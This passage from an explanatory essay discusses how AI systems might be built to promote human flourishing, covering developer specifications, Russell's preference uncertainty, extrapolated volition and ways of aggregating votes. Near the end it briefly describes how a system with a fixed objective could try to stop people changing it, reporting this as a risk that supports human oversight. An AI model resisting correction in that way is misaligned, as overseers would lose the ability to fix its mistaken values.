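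Developers' documents also give users considerable authority. In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, being helpful means caring about people's "deep interests and intentions" and not merely pleasing them. The company also wants its models to treat users as adults who can determine what is good for them. These aims can conflict, for example when a lonely man wants to talk to a chatbot all night. Anthropic generally prefers to develop a model's judgment in such cases rather than give it strict rules, and it doesn't use "good values" to mean a fixed set of correct ones.

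According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but its models should not pursue it autonomously. Models should follow a chain of command that includes the company's published rules and instructions from developers and users. If they obeyed only the instructions OpenAI thought good for society, the company would be settling moral questions for everyone. In an earlier post, OpenAI wrote that models should empower users "to make their own best decisions".

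OpenAI also says that it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit rather than for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". To apply this, somebody has to decide which time is beneficial. A hedonist would ask whether the lonely man enjoyed his night, and a desire theorist whether he got what he wanted. VanderWeele would also ask what it did to his friendships. The company can leave much of this decision to the man, but it still has to choose what the model does when he hasn't said.

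### Whether a definition has to come first

In the town, the developers' omission ruined people's relationships, which could support the view that we must define flourishing before building systems to promote it. But *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that some omissions are unavoidable, however good the engineering. Employment contracts can't cover every situation either, and they work because employees also consider what their community thinks is wrong. On this view, AI systems need a similar ability more than a perfect objective.

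That is a convincing reason not to wait for a complete definition. But we still need to judge which norms are good, since the people around Irena may think it proper for an employer to choose her friends.

The British computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed in 2019 that a system should aim to satisfy human preferences but start out uncertain about what they are. It would learn about them mainly from what people do. The uncertainty gives it a reason to let people correct it. Suppose a system estimates that a plan has a 60 per cent chance of improving people's lives by 10 units and a 40 per cent chance of making them worse by 10. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. If the system first asks someone who knows the answer, it will act only when the plan is good, and the expected value is 6.

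An AI system can learn what people value without anyone writing a list of goods. If people give up overtime to see their friends, the system can learn that they care about more than money. But it can learn this only if its developers have allowed for the possibility, and asking people helps only if they know better than the system does.

Russell's approach also assumes a view of what makes a life go well, because it measures success by people's preferences. It therefore faces the familiar problems of desire theories. A system that watched Irena would learn that she wants to stay where she is, and one that watched an addict might learn that he wants his drug.

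In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI system should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought better and were more like the people they wished to be. The system would then act where those wishes agree. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the idea at length in 2014, as a way to avoid imposing one generation's mistaken moral views on all later ones.

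A better-informed Irena might want her freedom, so this approach offers a basis for criticising her situation that is hard to find in Russell's. But she doesn't actually have that wish, which is also the objection to theories that count the desires she would have with full information. The result may also depend on the order in which she learns things. She might come to value independence if she first learned about life in the city, but value the household more if she first learned about other people's loneliness. Choosing between these versions of her requires some idea of what counts as an improvement.

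### Whom to ask and how to combine the answers

All these approaches depend on choices about whose wishes matter. Suppose a system ignores every theory of well-being and asks people in the valley to vote. Assume that Cleo will exist either way, that everyone votes for the plan that gives them the better life, and that the four extra people would vote for the plan that lets them exist. The system has to predict the votes of anyone who can't answer.

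| Who counts | Votes, mine to orchard | Total well-being, mine to orchard |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 1 to 1 | 130 to 120 |
| Ana, Ben and Cleo | 1 to 2 | 160 to 180 |
| Ana, Ben, Cleo and the four extra people | 5 to 2 | 200 to 180 |
| All of these and Dov | 5 to 3 | No figure for Dov |

The winner depends on who is included. If only Ana and Ben are, it also depends on whether the system counts votes or adds up well-being. Letting users decide means using only the top row. Eckersley noted that a system that pools the preferences of existing people may already commit its designers to something like a person-affecting view and give people alive today control over the future. Yudkowsky would also start with people now alive, but he would include others if those now alive would want that on reflection. That seems fairer to Cleo, though she still depends on the goodwill of people who might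 gain from ignoring her.

Arrow's theorem again limits how the system can combine people's answers if it has only their rankings. With more information, it still has to compare gains and losses between people. Russell, drawing on Harsanyi's theorem, leaned towards adding preferences up, which faces the usual objections to sums. Yudkowsky would have the system act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, but if Ana and Ben still disagree after full reflection, it will do nothing and the orchard will stay.

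An AI system that asks people what they want has to choose when to ask, which raises again the question of how to judge a whole life. The students who held a hand in cold water would have given different answers during the experiment and after it. Irena might have asked for help to leave at twenty, but at fifty she wouldn't. People's preferences about the future also include their impatience, so a system that learned those preferences without correction could adopt a positive rate of pure time preference that nobody had defended.

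Learning from people therefore lets developers avoid writing a full list of goods, and lets the list differ from one person to another. Developers still have to choose whom to consult, when to ask, how far to correct the answers and how to combine them. Replacing the list with these choices is arguably progress, because people who will never agree about God or pleasure can agree to vote, but they still have to decide who gets a vote.

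### Fixing a mistake in place

Defining flourishing too early could also entrench moral errors. If the Athenians had built a powerful system to promote flourishing as Aristotle understood it, the system might have kept the people he considered natural slaves enslaved long after everyone else had changed their minds. People today are probably wrong about something too, and they can't keep errors they haven't noticed out of their definition.

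A system that pursues a fixed objective may also make the mistake harder to correct. If it could predict that people would change its objective, and that less of what it now pursues would come about as a result, it would have a reason to stop them. Anthropic asks its models to put support for human oversight above even their broader ethical principles, partly because training may have given them mistaken values. It also expects parts of the document that sets out this priority to look wrong later, and intends to revise them. But whoever controls changes to a system's objective could also make it worse.

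Refusing to define flourishing also has risks. Companies will still train systems to raise some number, and without an agreed account of what is good for people, they may well choose revenue or time spent on an app, because those are easy to measure. A rough definition can help without becoming the objective. If a system raises a company's profits while its users report fewer friends each year, VanderWeele's five domains are enough to show that someone should investigate. People can add a sixth domain later, and a mistake in the list does less damage when nobody has trained a system to maximise the domains on it.

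Uncertainty about the definition is also a reason to prefer choices that people can undo. The valley can keep its orchard now and still open the mine in ten years, but it can't easily get Dov's trees back once the mine is open. If it waits, though, Ana loses ten years of whatever the mine would have done for her.
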